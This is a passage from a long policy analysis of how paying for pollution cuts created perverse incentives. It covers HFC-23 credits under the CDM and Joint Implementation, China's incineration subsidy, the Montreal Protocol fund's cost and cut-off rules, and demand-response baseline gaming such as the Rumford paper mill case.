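The 1 per cent limit largely dealt with the waste-gas ratio. The lowest ratio anyone had found in the monitoring reports was Haike's 1.1 per cent, so a plant would gain nothing by making extra waste. The limit was less effective against overproduction of refrigerant. An extra kilogram of refrigerant below the production ceiling would still earn €1.17 in credits, more than the roughly €1.03 its raw materials cost in 2010. At $7 a credit, about what these projects were getting in October 2011, it would earn 82 US cents.

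The revision also took effect late, because it applied to a plant only after the plant's current crediting period ended. For the twelve plants that Munnings and colleagues studied, those periods ended between June 2013 and April 2016, after the European Union, the main market, had banned these credits. The meeting that adopted the revision also renewed the Ulsan project in South Korea from January 2010 on the old terms. In a press release, *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue*, the Environmental Investigation Agency estimated that Ulsan could receive up to 4.3 million credits as a result. The group thought the only remedy was to abolish HFC-23 credits.

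The board had also considered a bonus for plants that burned the waste gas from their newer, uncredited production lines. Such a plant could have earned credits at 1.2 per cent on its old lines if the uncredited burning at least matched the extra credits. The CDM Methodologies Panel's *Approaches for AM0001* pointed out that the bonus could reward extra waste. In its example, a factory makes 30,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 on old lines and 2,000 tonnes on a new one with a waste ratio of 2 per cent. The bonus is worth 702,000 credits, but the new line produces waste equivalent to only 468,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The owner could qualify by raising the new line's ratio to 3 per cent (the panel's figure of 2.5 per cent would not be enough). A factory with no new line would have a reason to build one. The panel therefore recommended restricting the bonus to sites that already had an uncredited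 line of a minimum size.

### Calel's argument about commitment

The economist Raphael Calel thought that a lower ceiling did not address the deeper problem. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (2011), a comment on Schneider's article, he described a game between a developer and the CDM's board. The developer first decides whether to start a polluting project that is profitable only with credits. If the developer starts it, the board decides whether to issue credits for cleaning up the pollution.

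Suppose a project would emit 100 tonnes without an incinerator and 2 tonnes with one, while the developer's next-best investment would emit 1 tonne. The board would prefer the developer to choose the other investment. Once the project is running, though, the board can only choose between 100 tonnes and 2, so it issues the credits. The developer foresees this and goes ahead, even if the board has announced that it will refuse. This happens even though the board makes no mistake about the baseline and knows that the project has increased emissions. Repeating the game does not help, because a developer that always goes ahead leaves the board with the same choice every time.

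The board's treatment of new HCFC-22 factories doesn't fit this theory well. The CDM refused them credits even when they released their HFC-23 into the air. One reason may be that the decision lay partly with governments, whose deadlock kept the refusal in place as a binding commitment would have.

Calel's argument fits the existing plants better. They had incinerators and might switch them off if they lost their credits. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, China threatened in 2011 to release all its HFC-23 unless the European Union reversed its ban. Calel concluded that the board needed a credible way to withhold credits, and that without one it might be better to pay for this kind of clean-up directly through a multilateral fund, as Schneider had also suggested.

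### Russian plants without the ceilings

Joint Implementation was the Kyoto Protocol's parallel scheme for projects in countries that had their own emission targets. Each country held allowances for the emissions its target permitted, and it had to cancel one for each credit it issued. In theory, this reduced the need for strict international rules, because a government that approved credits for reductions that never happened would have to make up the difference with real cuts elsewhere.

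The protection failed in countries whose targets were well above what they would have emitted anyway, because they had allowances to spare. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) found that about 95 per cent of the scheme's credits came from such countries. Russia was one of the largest issuers. National governments oversaw 97 per cent of the projects, according to *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* (Climate Home News).

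Schneider and Anja Kollmuss examined three of the Russian projects in a separate article in *Nature Climate Change* in August 2015. The projects burned HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), another potent greenhouse gas that chemical plants produce as waste. Their project documents included safeguards when they started earning credits in 2008. The projects removed the safeguards in 2011, and their waste gas rose to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. The plants burned the additional gas and collected credits for it.

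This evidence rules out some explanations that remain open in China. Higher demand for the plants' products cannot explain the rise in waste gas, because production of the main product did not increase to match, as Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reported. An ageing catalyst might explain a change at one plant, but all three projects increased their waste gas at the same time, just after the limits ended. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Kollmuss said that researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts. Michael Yulkin, of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre, rejected the accusation.

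The CDM's ceilings probably prevented the kind of surge that occurred in Russia. Plants in China had a similar reason to make more waste, and monitoring reports suggest they had the technical ability, but most stayed close to the limit. Changshu 3F even reduced its ratio to reach it. The size of the surge prevented is hard to estimate from only three Russian projects, two of them possibly at the same company's sites. However, the ceilings did not bring waste down to the level plants would have chosen without credits, as Haike's uncredited months show.

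The two schemes also differed in who could raise a plant's limit. A Chinese plant needed approval from an international board, whereas a Russian project answered to its own government. That government had spare allowances to cancel, so it lost little by issuing excess credits, which brought money into the country. Kollmuss and colleagues estimated that about three-quarters of all Joint Implementation credits probably did not represent additional reductions, and that their use may have raised global emissions by some 600 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

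## What happened when the HFC-23 credits ended

The European Union stopped paying for the destruction of HFC-23, although Calel doubted that anyone paying for it could credibly stop once the plants were running. Meng's *Struggle over “super” greenhouse gas* reports that EU members had accounted for over 80 per cent of purchases from CDM projects. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) barred HFC-23 credits from the EU's carbon market from 1 January 2013. Companies could still use credits for gas burned before then to cover their 2012 emissions, but only until 30 April 2013.

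The Commission objected that EU governments were also paying, through the Montreal Protocol's fund, to phase out the refrigerant whose production the credits encouraged. It argued that HFC-23 destruction could continue without credits, because most of the plants were in the more advanced developing countries, which could afford such cheap reductions, and past credit revenue should have been enough to pay for them. But the EU could not require anyone to spend that revenue on destroying HFC-23.

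Credit prices were already falling. A CDM credit cost €12.85 in April 2011, according to Eco-Business' *China denies breach of carbon credit rules cited in confidential documents*, and €6.30 late that year. The average in 2013 was €0.37, according to a World Bank report hosted by UN CC:Learn. The ban contributed to the fall, but so did oversupply. Existing projects under the two Kyoto schemes could have supplied at least 3.5 billion credits between 2014 and 2020, and the Bank expected buyers for about 1.2 billion at most. It warned that some projects might stop cutting emissions altogether and vent their gases. HFC-23 plants were in a worse position than most because New Zealand, Australia, Canada and California had also decided to exclude their credits.

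### Who warned that plants would vent the gas

Before the proposed European ban on HFC-23 credits became law, campaigners accused China of threatening to release its HFC-23. Carbon Market Watch's *China threatens massive venting of super greenhouse gases* (2010) named Chen Huan, deputy director of the China CDM Fund, among those attacking the proposal. The fund managed the government's share of the credit income.

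Xie Fei, the fund's revenue manager, was clearer in November 2011, when he told a Bloomberg reporter at a trade fair in Singapore, "If there's no trading of credits, they'll stop incinerating the gases." He said almost all the big Chinese producers had told him they would stop because they could not bear the cost and would lose competitiveness. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China’s greenhouse gas vent threat in bid to extort billions* called this an attempt at blackmail. Xie told Meng that he had only passed on the views of Chinese firms and that "it was not a threat".

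Xie may have been sincere, but an honest forecast puts the same pressure on a buyer as a threat does. He asked why a firm would destroy HFC-23 without carbon trading or a legal requirement, but he worked for the Chinese government, which could have made his forecast false by imposing that requirement whenever it chose.

The claim about cost was weak, since burning the HFC-23 produced with each kilogram of refrigerant cost less than 10 euro cents. A plant that paid this would be at a slight disadvantage against Chinese factories outside the CDM that vented the gas for free. But the Chinese plants in the CDM had by then earned 256 million credits, worth over €1.6 billion even at the low price of late 2011. The Environmental Investigation Agency estimated the cost of burning all the gas covered by those credits at about €43.5 million.

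Indian producers made similar remarks. Bose (2013) reports in *HFC-23 emissions on the rise* that the HCFC-22 director at Gujarat Fluorochemicals told the Environmental Investigation Agency in an interview that, without the incentives, "there is no commercial justification to continue to incinerate". The company did not respond when Bose asked about the interview.

Gujarat Fluorochemicals earned more than $750 million from credits between 2006 and 2013, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency (2024). It used the profits to build a chemicals complex that included a new 40,000-tonne HCFC plant, which could produce more of the HFC-23 waste the company had been paid to destroy.

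### How far the plants carried it out

Some incinerators stopped. The South Korean plant, at Ulsan, shut its down in November 2012. For almost three years after India's CDM projects ended in 2013, Indian producers could legally vent HFC-23. Aircraft measurements in the summer of 2016 suggest that a substantial share of India's HFC-23 was escaping.

The best evidence for developing countries as a whole comes from atmospheric measurements. Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, calculated that world emissions in 2014 would have been 20,800 tonnes if plants in developing countries had burned none of their HFC-23. Air samples implied emissions of 14,500 tonnes, which is 6,300 tonnes less. CDM plants had kept 9,000 tonnes out of the air at the scheme's peak in 2011, so this difference suggests that much of the burning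 continued without credits. The estimate depends on the waste ratios assumed for each country. The researchers concluded that operators had switched off some but not all of the equipment, and that new factories had added emissions.

Some owners may have kept cutting emissions because they expected another payment. *China to subsidise carbon cuts from HFC 23 projects* (Reklev 2015) describes a German-funded study of all types of CDM projects. The study found that only about 7 per cent of projects expected to stop cutting emissions, although credit income was sufficient for fewer than 3 per cent. The reasons for continuing included contracts, regulations, money already spent and hope of other support.

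### China's subsidy and India's order

In 2015 China's planning agency announced a subsidy for burning HFC-23, backdated to 2014, to keep emissions from soaring again. The rate started at 4 yuan ($0.65) per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. The *HFC-23 and China Policy Brief* (2024), from the environmental policy institute IGSD, lists the later rates as 3.5 yuan for 2015, 3 for 2016, 2.5 for 2017, 2 for 2018 and 1 for 2019. The subsidy ended in 2020.

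The subsidy was much smaller than the credits but still more than it cost to burn the gas. Changshu 3F stood to receive 40 million yuan for 2014, and analysts at the consultancy Idea Carbon expected 25 million of that to be profit, four times what the company earned in total that year. That left at most 15 million yuan for burning the gas, or about 1.5 yuan for each of the 10 million tonnes covered. On that estimate, the subsidy remained above cost until 2018.

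At the lower rate of 4 yuan, no one would make refrigerant just for the subsidy, but plants could still profit from producing extra waste unless the scheme capped the ratio as the CDM had. A plant with a 3 per cent ratio received about 1.4 yuan for the waste from each kilogram of refrigerant, which had sold for about 14 yuan a kilogram in 2010. A tonne of HFC-23, however, brought in about 29,000 yuan after the cost of burning it, while the material in it could have made refrigerant worth about 17,000 yuan. That advantage disappeared when the rate fell to 3 yuan for 2016.

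The warnings did not persuade the EU to reverse its ban, but the Chinese government paid its producers more than their costs because it worried about what would happen otherwise. This is good evidence that the ability to resume a harmful activity is worth money to whoever has it. There is weaker evidence that a state can use that ability against other states. The Environmental Investigation Agency reported that China had blocked a North American proposal, at Montreal Protocol meetings in 2009 and 2010, to pay uncredited plants the actual cost of destruction. That would fit a government holding out for more money, but the agency was campaigning against the credits, and Xie denied making any threat. If a pause fund stopped paying, an official could give a similar warning about his country's AI companies, and it would be equally hard to tell whether he was reporting their intentions or bargaining.

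On 13 October 2016 India's government directed all five of the country's HCFC-22 plants to burn their HFC-23, according to Business Standard's *India to eliminate super greenhouse gas HFC-23*. The article reports that the environment minister, Anil Madhav Dave, said companies had to absorb the cost and build enough storage for times when an incinerator was out of action. Producers certify each year what they did with the gas, and state pollution boards are responsible for compliance, according to APCTT, a UN technology centre for Asia and the Pacific.

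India announced the order during talks in Kigali, Rwanda, on phasing down HFCs. China and some other developing countries were asking richer ones there to pay for incineration, according to the Centre for Science and Environment's *At Kigali climate meet, India announces domestic law to eliminate emissions* (2016). The talks produced the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol. Since 1 January 2020, it has required each country that makes HCFCs or HFCs to ensure that its factories destroy their HFC-23 "to the extent practicable", using approved technology, and to report what each factory emits. These requirements applied to China from 15 September 2021, when it also banned direct releases and required plants to stop production if they could neither burn nor store the gas.

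### Measuring the gas in the air

Analysts usually calculate a country's reported HFC-23 emissions by multiplying its reported HCFC-22 production by the ratio of HFC-23 waste to HCFC-22, then subtracting the HFC-23 that its factories report burning. If a factory understates its production or overstates its burning, the reported emissions are too low.

Scientists can estimate global HFC-23 emissions from air samples, without relying on reported figures. Stanley and colleagues used data from five remote stations, in Ireland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania, where instruments can measure the gas up to 12 times a day. HFC-23 lasts about 228 years and mixes throughout the atmosphere, so the rise in its concentration shows how much the world has released.

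Stanley and colleagues estimated that global HFC-23 emissions in 2018 were 15,900 tonnes, give or take 900, the highest figure on record at the time. They used a model that divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes and tracks how air moves between them. A rough calculation gives a similar result. One part per trillion of the atmosphere is about 12,400 tonnes of HFC-23, and the concentration was rising by 1.1 parts per trillion a year, or about 13,600 tonnes. Emissions also had to replace the roughly 1,700 tonnes that broke down that year, out of about 386,000 tonnes (31 parts per trillion) already in the air. Together, these amounts give total emissions of about 15,300 tonnes.

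China had reported cutting its HFC-23 emissions by 45 per cent in 2015, 93 per cent in 2016 and 98 per cent in 2017. Together with India's order, these cuts should have brought world emissions down to 2,400 tonnes. The table gives emissions in tonnes. The first two rows come from Stanley and colleagues, and the last two from UN scientific panels and other research that the Environmental Investigation Agency compiled.

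| Year | Expected from reports and known sources | Inferred from air samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 20,800 | 14,500 |
| 2017 | 2,400 | 14,900 |
| 2019 | about 2,300 | 17,300 |
| 2022 | 1,470 to 3,540 | 13,900 |

Global samples don't show who released the gas, but researchers can use weather records to trace bursts of polluted air at stations downwind of industrial regions back to their origin. Such studies found that emissions from eastern China rose from about 5,000 tonnes in 2008 to 9,500 in 2019, and that their locations matched those of known HCFC-22 factories. A UN panel attributed 18 to 55 per cent of the 2015–2022 global gap to unreported emissions from China. India, Russia and the United States have no comparable regional measurements, so the source of much of the rest is unknown.

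Secret HCFC-22 production is another possible explanation. At a waste ratio of 3 per cent, unreported production would have had to exceed 400,000 tonnes in 2017 to explain the whole gap, which is over 40 per cent of the reported world total. Chinese authorities have caught illegal producers, but in the two cases from 2020 they confiscated only a little over 12 tonnes. Secret production may account for part of the gap, but incinerators that burned less HFC-23 than their owners claimed seem likelier to account for most of China's share.

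### A duty that no one checks

While the CDM was paying plants to destroy HFC-23, its records matched atmospheric measurements. Emissions fell from 2006 to 2009 by about as much as the plants' reports implied, even though the plants burned some gas they need not have made. A large gap between reported and measured emissions opened in 2015, after the credits had ended. Stanley and colleagues estimate that developing countries destroyed less HFC-23 in each of the next three years than at any time since 2007.

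China was still paying for HFC-23 destruction, so replacing a payment with a law does not explain this. Its government claims that public money supported the destruction of 65,300 tonnes of HFC-23 by June 2020, according to the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies. If the air samples are right, some of that destruction probably never happened. The difference may be in how destruction was checked. CDM plants had to satisfy an international board before they received credits, and campaigners could examine their monitoring reports. No international board oversaw China's subsidy. Other things changed in the same years, including the number of factories, so the comparison supports this explanation but does not prove it.

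The Kigali duty has also had mixed results. Emissions fell by about 20 per cent between 2019 and 2022, as the duty and China's ban took effect, but they still equalled about 1.2 per cent of HCFC-22 production. A plant that destroys its HFC-23 properly should be able to keep the figure near 0.1 per cent. The duty relies on what governments choose to report. Russia reported zero HFC-23 emissions for 2021 under the Montreal Protocol, but about 1,100 tonnes to the UN climate convention.

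Wealthy countries have the problem too. Researchers measured the air around a Chemours plant at Dordrecht in the Netherlands for seven weeks in 2022 and estimated that it was emitting 47 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, while the company had reported 10.4 tonnes. Even the higher figure was only about 0.19 per cent of the plant's HCFC-22 output, so the plant must have been destroying most of its HFC-23.

There is much less evidence that a duty to limit HFC-23 emissions works well when someone checks compliance. Some comes from Mexico's Quimobásicos plant, which had earned an estimated $136 million from credits by 2011. In 2021 the Montreal Protocol's fund approved another $3.8 million to deal with the plant's HFC-23, this time with a limit of 0.1 kilograms of HFC-23 per 100 kilograms of refrigerant. By Mexico's own figures, its HFC-23 emissions fell from 129 tonnes in 2021 to 32 tonnes in 2022.

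## How the Montreal Protocol's fund pays factories to close

The Multilateral Fund had spent three decades helping factories in developing countries give up chemicals that damage the ozone layer before it paid Quimobásicos to control its HFC-23. Governments created the fund in London in 1990, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007). It pays a factory's cost of complying, whereas the CDM let a factory collect the market price of the emissions it avoided.

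Richer countries pay into the fund. A developing country qualifies for support if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs and halons (chemicals for putting out fires) per person in the treaty's early years, and 148 countries qualified in 2012. An Executive Committee of seven developed and seven developing countries approves the projects, and four agencies, including the World Bank, carry them out. By 2013 the committee had approved about $3 billion, according to the UN Environment Programme's press release *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013).

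The Protocol legally requires the countries that receive this money to cut each group of chemicals on a fixed schedule, and the fund helps them keep to it. No one has to estimate what a factory would have done without the money, because the schedule determines how much each country must cut. Unlike under the CDM, a country does not lose money by passing its own ban. One funding agreement published by UNEP even makes further payments conditional on an enforceable system of licences and quotas.

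Donors have not always paid on time. By November 1995 they had contributed $425 million of the $537 million they had pledged since 1991, and the fund had only about $1 million left to allocate. Eight countries of the former communist bloc owed three-quarters of the arrears from the first four years. That year's project requests exceeded the pledges, and the fund's executive committee warned that developing countries might phase out the chemicals more slowly as a result. The figures are from UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee to the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (1995).

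### Agreed incremental costs

Suppose a company that makes refrigerators for shops wants to switch from HFCs to propane. It needs new tools and fire protection, and its materials may cost more for a while. The fund counts both the equipment and the temporary rise in running costs as "agreed" incremental costs, so called because its committee has to accept the figures.

The committee's current guidelines, which it settled in December 2024, set a ceiling for each industry. The ceiling for commercial refrigeration is $16.50 per kilogram of HFCs that the company uses in a year, and running costs can normally account for up to $5.50 of that, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025). The refrigerator company could therefore receive at most $1.65 million, or $1.2 million if the switch cost only that much.

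The fund does not cover all of a factory's costs. In 1995 the committee refused to pay for avoidable improvements in technology. It also reduced grants to factories that export to developed countries. A factory that sells 40 per cent of its output to those countries receives 70 per cent of its costs, and one that sells them more than 70 per cent receives nothing.

Closing a factory also costs its owner future income. For companies that manufacture HFCs, the committee will therefore consider lost profit, compensation for displaced workers and the cost of dismantling the plant. Lost profit can be large, so paying incremental cost can be expensive. It was cheap for HFC-23 because factories could burn the gas and keep making refrigerant.

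In 2010, David Doniger of NRDC proposed that the CDM pay for HFC-23 destruction in this way, issuing only enough credits to cover the extra costs and a reasonable return on the investment. The plant in the earlier table spends about €0.9 million a year to burn 300 tonnes of HFC-23. At €10 a credit, 90,000 credits would cover this, whereas the plant earned 3.51 million credits under the original rules. Even if a generous return doubled the number, the plant would receive only one credit for about every 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent it prevented. A buyer could use that credit to justify one tonne of its own emissions, and the other 19 tonnes would be a net reduction.

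The plant's owner would also have little reason to make extra waste, because the fund would cover only the cost of burning it and he would have less refrigerant to sell. He might still exaggerate the cost of burning, since he knows more about his plant than the fund does, but ceilings like those for refrigeration limit what he can gain.

Doniger also wanted governments to make HFC-23 destruction a condition of running an HCFC-22 plant, and the Multilateral Fund to cover the costs at plants in developing countries that received no CDM support. Governments broadly accepted this in the Kigali Amendment, and under the 2024 guidelines the fund can cover the cost of HFC-23 control.

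### Cut-off dates for new factories

Compensating owners for lost profit can also encourage them to build new factories. Someone who expects the government to ban a product in five years would normally hesitate to build a factory for it. If he expects a fund to replace whatever profit the ban costs him, he can build as if no ban were coming. The committee tries to prevent this by refusing to pay for factories built after a certain date.

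| Chemicals | No funding for capacity installed after | Date of decision |
|---|---|---|
| All ozone-depleting substances | July 1995 | 1995 |
| HCFCs, for factories that use them | 21 September 2007 | April 2010 |
| HFCs, for countries with a 2020–2022 baseline | 1 January 2020 | October 2016 |
| HFCs, for countries with a 2024–2026 baseline | 1 January 2024 | October 2016 |

The committee justified the 1995 rule by citing "technological advances". By then a company building a new factory could often choose a safer chemical, so it had less claim to compensation for choosing the old one. The rule also gave companies no time to build factories before the deadline.

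The HCFC date is the last day of a conference in Montreal where governments brought forward the HCFC phase-out. The committee did not adopt it until April 2010, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2010), so anyone who had built a factory in between found out afterwards that it did not qualify. The rule applies to factories that use HCFCs to make products such as foam and air conditioners, but not to the chemical plants that make the HCFCs.

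But the 2007 date was also a concession. Because HCFCs damage the ozone layer, the 1995 rule had already excluded every factory that began using them after July 1995. At the 2007 conference, governments told the committee to change this, and factories built in the intervening 12 years became eligible. Since the first deadline was extended, a company that builds after the present one might reasonably hope for another extension.

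The committee also changed its mind about paying the same factory twice. In the 1990s some companies took grants to replace CFCs with HCFCs, and the committee later decided to exclude the resulting HCFC use from further funding. In 2010 it agreed to pay the full cost of a second conversion if the country needed that conversion to meet its targets, or if the conversion was among the cheapest ways to meet them. This resembles the commitment problem that Calel described in the CDM. Once a factory exists, its emissions count towards the national total whether or not it deserves a grant, so a fund meant to reduce that total has a reason to pay.

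For HFCs, governments announced the cut-off dates in advance. When they adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016, China and most other developing countries had more than three years before their cut-off, and a smaller group, including India, had more than seven. A company that knew about the phase-down could build an HFC factory in that time and still qualify for a grant. The long notice may have been needed to win agreement from countries whose industries were still growing, but it made the rule less effective at discouraging new construction.

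A factory built after the deadline is legal, but it has to fit within the country's limit on HFCs, and the company or its government must pay for any conversion. In May 2025 the committee made a small exception when it agreed to consider, case by case, energy-efficiency grants for companies that had installed HFC capacity before 2023 and were replacing the HFCs at their own expense. In countries with the 2020 deadline, factories built up to three years too late for a conversion grant could therefore receive some money.

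### What the fund bought from China

In April 2013 the committee agreed to pay China up to $385 million to end its HCFC production by 2030, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*. UNEP's press release put the figure at $380 million. China made 92 per cent of the HCFCs produced in developing countries. Its baseline was 434,297 tonnes a year, according to the World Bank's *China HCFC Phaseout Project Stage II* (2018).

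The full sum comes to about 89 US cents for each kilogram of annual production. HCFC-22, the main product, sold in China for roughly $2 a kilogram in 2010, so the fund was offering less than half of one year's sales revenue to end production permanently. CDM credits could pay a plant several times as much per kilogram every year. The fund could offer so little partly because the Protocol already obliged China to stop, so it didn't have to offer more than decades of future profits. For the second stage, the World Bank expected producers to bear $110 million of the $304 million cost.

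China controls production by giving each company an annual quota. Under the agreement, a company that surrenders some or all of its quota receives a fixed amount per kilogram. During the first stage, companies signed nine contracts to close production and 12 to reduce it. In September 2014 China announced that five firms would shut HCFC lines, according to the World Bank's *China Announces Major Reduction in Ozone Depleting Gases on International Ozone Day* (2014). Five of the country's 28 producers had closed permanently by 2018.

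The agreement also requires China to retire unused factory capacity. Otherwise, the remaining companies could start up idle lines and replace some of the production that the fund had paid to end. The first stage reduced production by 58,864 tonnes a year but removed almost 110,000 tonnes of annual capacity.

It is less clear how much the fund paid for idle capacity. UN News described the $385 million as covering unused capacity as well as production, though the first-stage grant depended on verified cuts in production. Companies received compensation by the kilogram, so they would probably have earned little for scrapping a line that had never run. But the second stage also offers compensation for closing capacity, so idle lines may have been worth something to their owners.

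An independent consultant appointed by the World Bank checks each year whether China has kept to its production limit. Companies must report their output and reach agreed milestones before they qualify for payment. China must dismantle production lines that make HCFCs solely for uses the Protocol controls, and a plant that accepts funding may not switch to making HCFCs as a raw material for other chemicals.

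That last condition matters because the Protocol does not limit HCFC-22 made as a raw material for products such as Teflon. A line that supplies both Teflon makers and refrigerant dealers can stay open, and inspectors then have to check how much gas the plant made and where it went. Doniger wanted to replace this exemption with permits for essential uses only. Governments have kept the exemption, although China reports to the committee on how its industry uses the gas.

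The fund pays in instalments. The first, $95 million over four years, was for freezing production in 2013 and cutting it by 10 per cent by 2015. China could receive more only after the fund had verified its progress. The fund also deducts any interest China earns on the money from later payments, which proved sensible because grants can be slow to pass through the government. By early 2018 the World Bank had released over 96 per cent of the grant for its first HCFC project in China, which also covered foam makers, but the government agency in charge had passed on only 66 per cent to the companies.

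The committee has applied the penalty clause in a country's agreement at least once, for non-compliance, in April 2010. In December 2024 it approved the third instalment of China's second stage, after receiving a verification report on 2023 production. China's HCFC production quota for 2026 is 151,411 tonnes, according to CHEAA, the association of Chinese appliance makers. That is about 35 per cent of the baseline.

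### Baselines that lie in the future

The Protocol limits each country's production to a percentage of its baseline, and governments have twice chosen future years for that baseline. In September 2007 they chose 2009 and 2010 for HCFCs, and in October 2016 they chose 2020 to 2022 for HFCs in China and most other developing countries. Anyone who read either agreement could see that producing more in those years would raise a country's limit.

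If a country makes 100,000 tonnes of HFCs in 2019 and the same amount in each year of the 2020–2022 baseline period, a 10 per cent cut from its baseline average leaves it with 90,000 tonnes. If it makes 130,000 tonnes a year during the baseline period instead, the same cut leaves it with 117,000 tonnes, more than it made in 2019. The actual limit also includes 65 per cent of the country's HCFC baseline, so high HCFC output in 2009 and 2010 loosens the limit on HFCs as well. China plans to cut its HFC production by 10 per cent by 2029, according to Climate Cooperation China.

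The cut-off date does not prevent this. A factory built in 2021 cannot get a conversion grant, but every tonne it made in 2021 and 2022 still counted towards the national baseline. Its owner could hope for a larger quota, and its government could hope to have more quota to give out. An older factory could gain in the same way by running more shifts.

The rules clearly gave China's producers an incentive to do this, but it is uncertain whether they did. A rise in national output would not prove it, because output would also have risen as HFCs replaced HCFCs and people bought more air conditioners. Better evidence would be factories making more than they could sell from 2020 to 2022, with prices falling in those years and recovering soon afterwards. No known public record gives HFC output for each plant, the way the CDM's monitoring reports did for HCFC-22.

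The committee has avoided the problem in smaller decisions by basing funding on years that had already ended. In May 2025, for example, it decided to fund the phase-out of imported foam chemicals containing HFCs only up to each country's average imports from 2022 to 2024. Importers could no longer increase their purchases for those years, although a government could still misreport them.

Under a 2010 decision, countries that wanted HCFC money early could base their starting point on the HCFC use they expected in 2009 and 2010, and the committee would adjust it when the actual figures came in. The adjustment stops a country from gaining by inflating its forecast, but does not prevent it from gaining by raising its actual use in those years.

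### Secret production of CFC-11

Before the HCFC agreement, the fund had paid China to close its CFC factories. The World Bank (2014) said these closures contributed directly to the world's compliance with the Protocol. By 2010 countries had reported ending almost all production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam.

In May 2018 scientists led by a team at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than it should. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012. The next year another group traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency had meanwhile found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Chinese authorities found some illegal producers, and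 by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

There is no known evidence that the factories the fund had paid to close were making CFC-11 again. The inspectors may well have been right about every site they visited, but they worked from a list of known producers, which would not have included a new workshop. Verified closure is therefore good evidence that a particular plant has stopped but much weaker evidence that production has stopped throughout the country.

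Closing plants can also make secret production more profitable if customers still want the product. In its March 2018 plan for China's second stage, two months before the CFC-11 findings came out, the World Bank warned that if HCFC production fell faster than demand, the shortage could lead to illegal production. This is one reason the fund pays foam makers to change their methods while it pays chemical companies to close plants.

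The same plan praised China's control of HFC-23, although air samples suggest that much more of the gas was escaping than China had reported. In May 2025 the committee asked the fund's staff to summarise recent scientific studies on HFC-23 in China.

CFC-11 emissions rose for about six years before scientists published the evidence. Governments have since asked the committee to help improve regional air monitoring. At its May 2025 meeting, the committee ordered draft guidelines for new monitoring stations and agreed to consider paying for three pilot projects.

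## Electricity users paid to switch off, including Bitcoin miners in Texas

Grid operators pay electricity users to cut back for a few hours at a time when demand comes close to what power stations can supply, whereas the Multilateral Fund pays factories to close for good. Steel mills, paper mills and oil companies take part in these programs, which are called demand response. The operator estimates each customer's baseline from past use. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the American Midwest, lets customers use their average load over certain days in the previous 45, according to an order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US wholesale power markets. MISO then pays the market price of electricity for the difference between the baseline and actual use.

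Suppose a cold store normally draws 4 megawatts on weekdays and electricity costs $60 per megawatt-hour. The grid operator sets the store's baseline by averaging its demand over ten daytime hours on each of five weekdays. That week the manager turns the thermostats down and leaves the doors open, so the store draws 6 megawatts. The extra 100 megawatt-hours cost him $6,000. The next week he returns to 4 megawatts and offers the operator a 2-megawatt reduction, which earns him $1,200 a day. He recovers the $6,000 in five days, and after 125 weekdays he has collected $150,000 for running the store as usual. The grid has supplied 100 megawatt-hours more than it would have without the scheme.

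If the operator pays the same price for reductions as the customer pays for power, the customer recovers the cost of the wasted electricity in as many days as the baseline period lasted. A longer period makes the trick more expensive, but even a baseline of 20 weekdays would cost this manager only $24,000.

The operator can also keep updating the baseline, so that ordinary days gradually bring an inflated one down. But if an honest customer cut back often, its baseline would fall too, and it would lose money for doing what the operator wanted. New England's grid operator dealt with this by leaving out of the average any day on which it had accepted a customer's offer to cut back. A customer whose offers it accepted every day therefore added no new days to the average and kept its first baseline indefinitely.

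### A paper mill and a baseball stadium

A paper mill in Rumford, Maine, exploited this rule in 2007, as FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes. The mill used about 95 megawatts around the clock and usually met almost all of that from its own generator, so it took little from the grid. The grid operator, ISO New England, calculated the first baseline from the power a customer took from the grid between 7 am and 6 pm over five business days. Richard Silkman, an energy consultant, proposed that the mill turn its generator down during those hours. The mill's draw from the grid jumped to between 30 and 45 megawatts just before 7 am and dropped to between 5 and 10 just after 6 pm, although its total use of electricity did not rise.

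The mill then went back to running its generator normally and offered a reduction nearly every working day at $50 per megawatt-hour, the lowest price the rules allowed. The market price was almost always higher, so ISO New England accepted almost every offer and the baseline did not change. The mill had expected to spend $120,000 on extra power during the baseline week and to earn it back within a week of joining. In just over six months, ISO New England paid $3.34 million for reductions that never happened. The mill received $2.84 million of this, and the consultancy and a middleman shared the rest.

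Before the mill joined, its senior managers repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and Silkman and his firm assured them that it was. ISO New England's market monitoring unit referred the case to FERC, which opened an investigation in March 2008. Five years later the company agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and give back its $2.84 million, without admitting or denying a violation. But it was bankrupt by then, and FERC accepted $3.04 million for both, so the company paid a penalty of $200,000.

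That sum was too small to be a deterrent. Ignoring legal costs, a company facing a $200,000 penalty would profit on average from the same scheme unless it had about a 90 per cent chance of getting caught. If FERC had collected the full $10 million, a chance of about 21 per cent would have been enough to make the scheme unprofitable on average. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE’s Demand Response Program* (2013) says FERC also imposed penalties of $7.5 million on the consultancy, $1.25 million on Silkman personally and $5 million on Lincoln, another company it accused of the same conduct.

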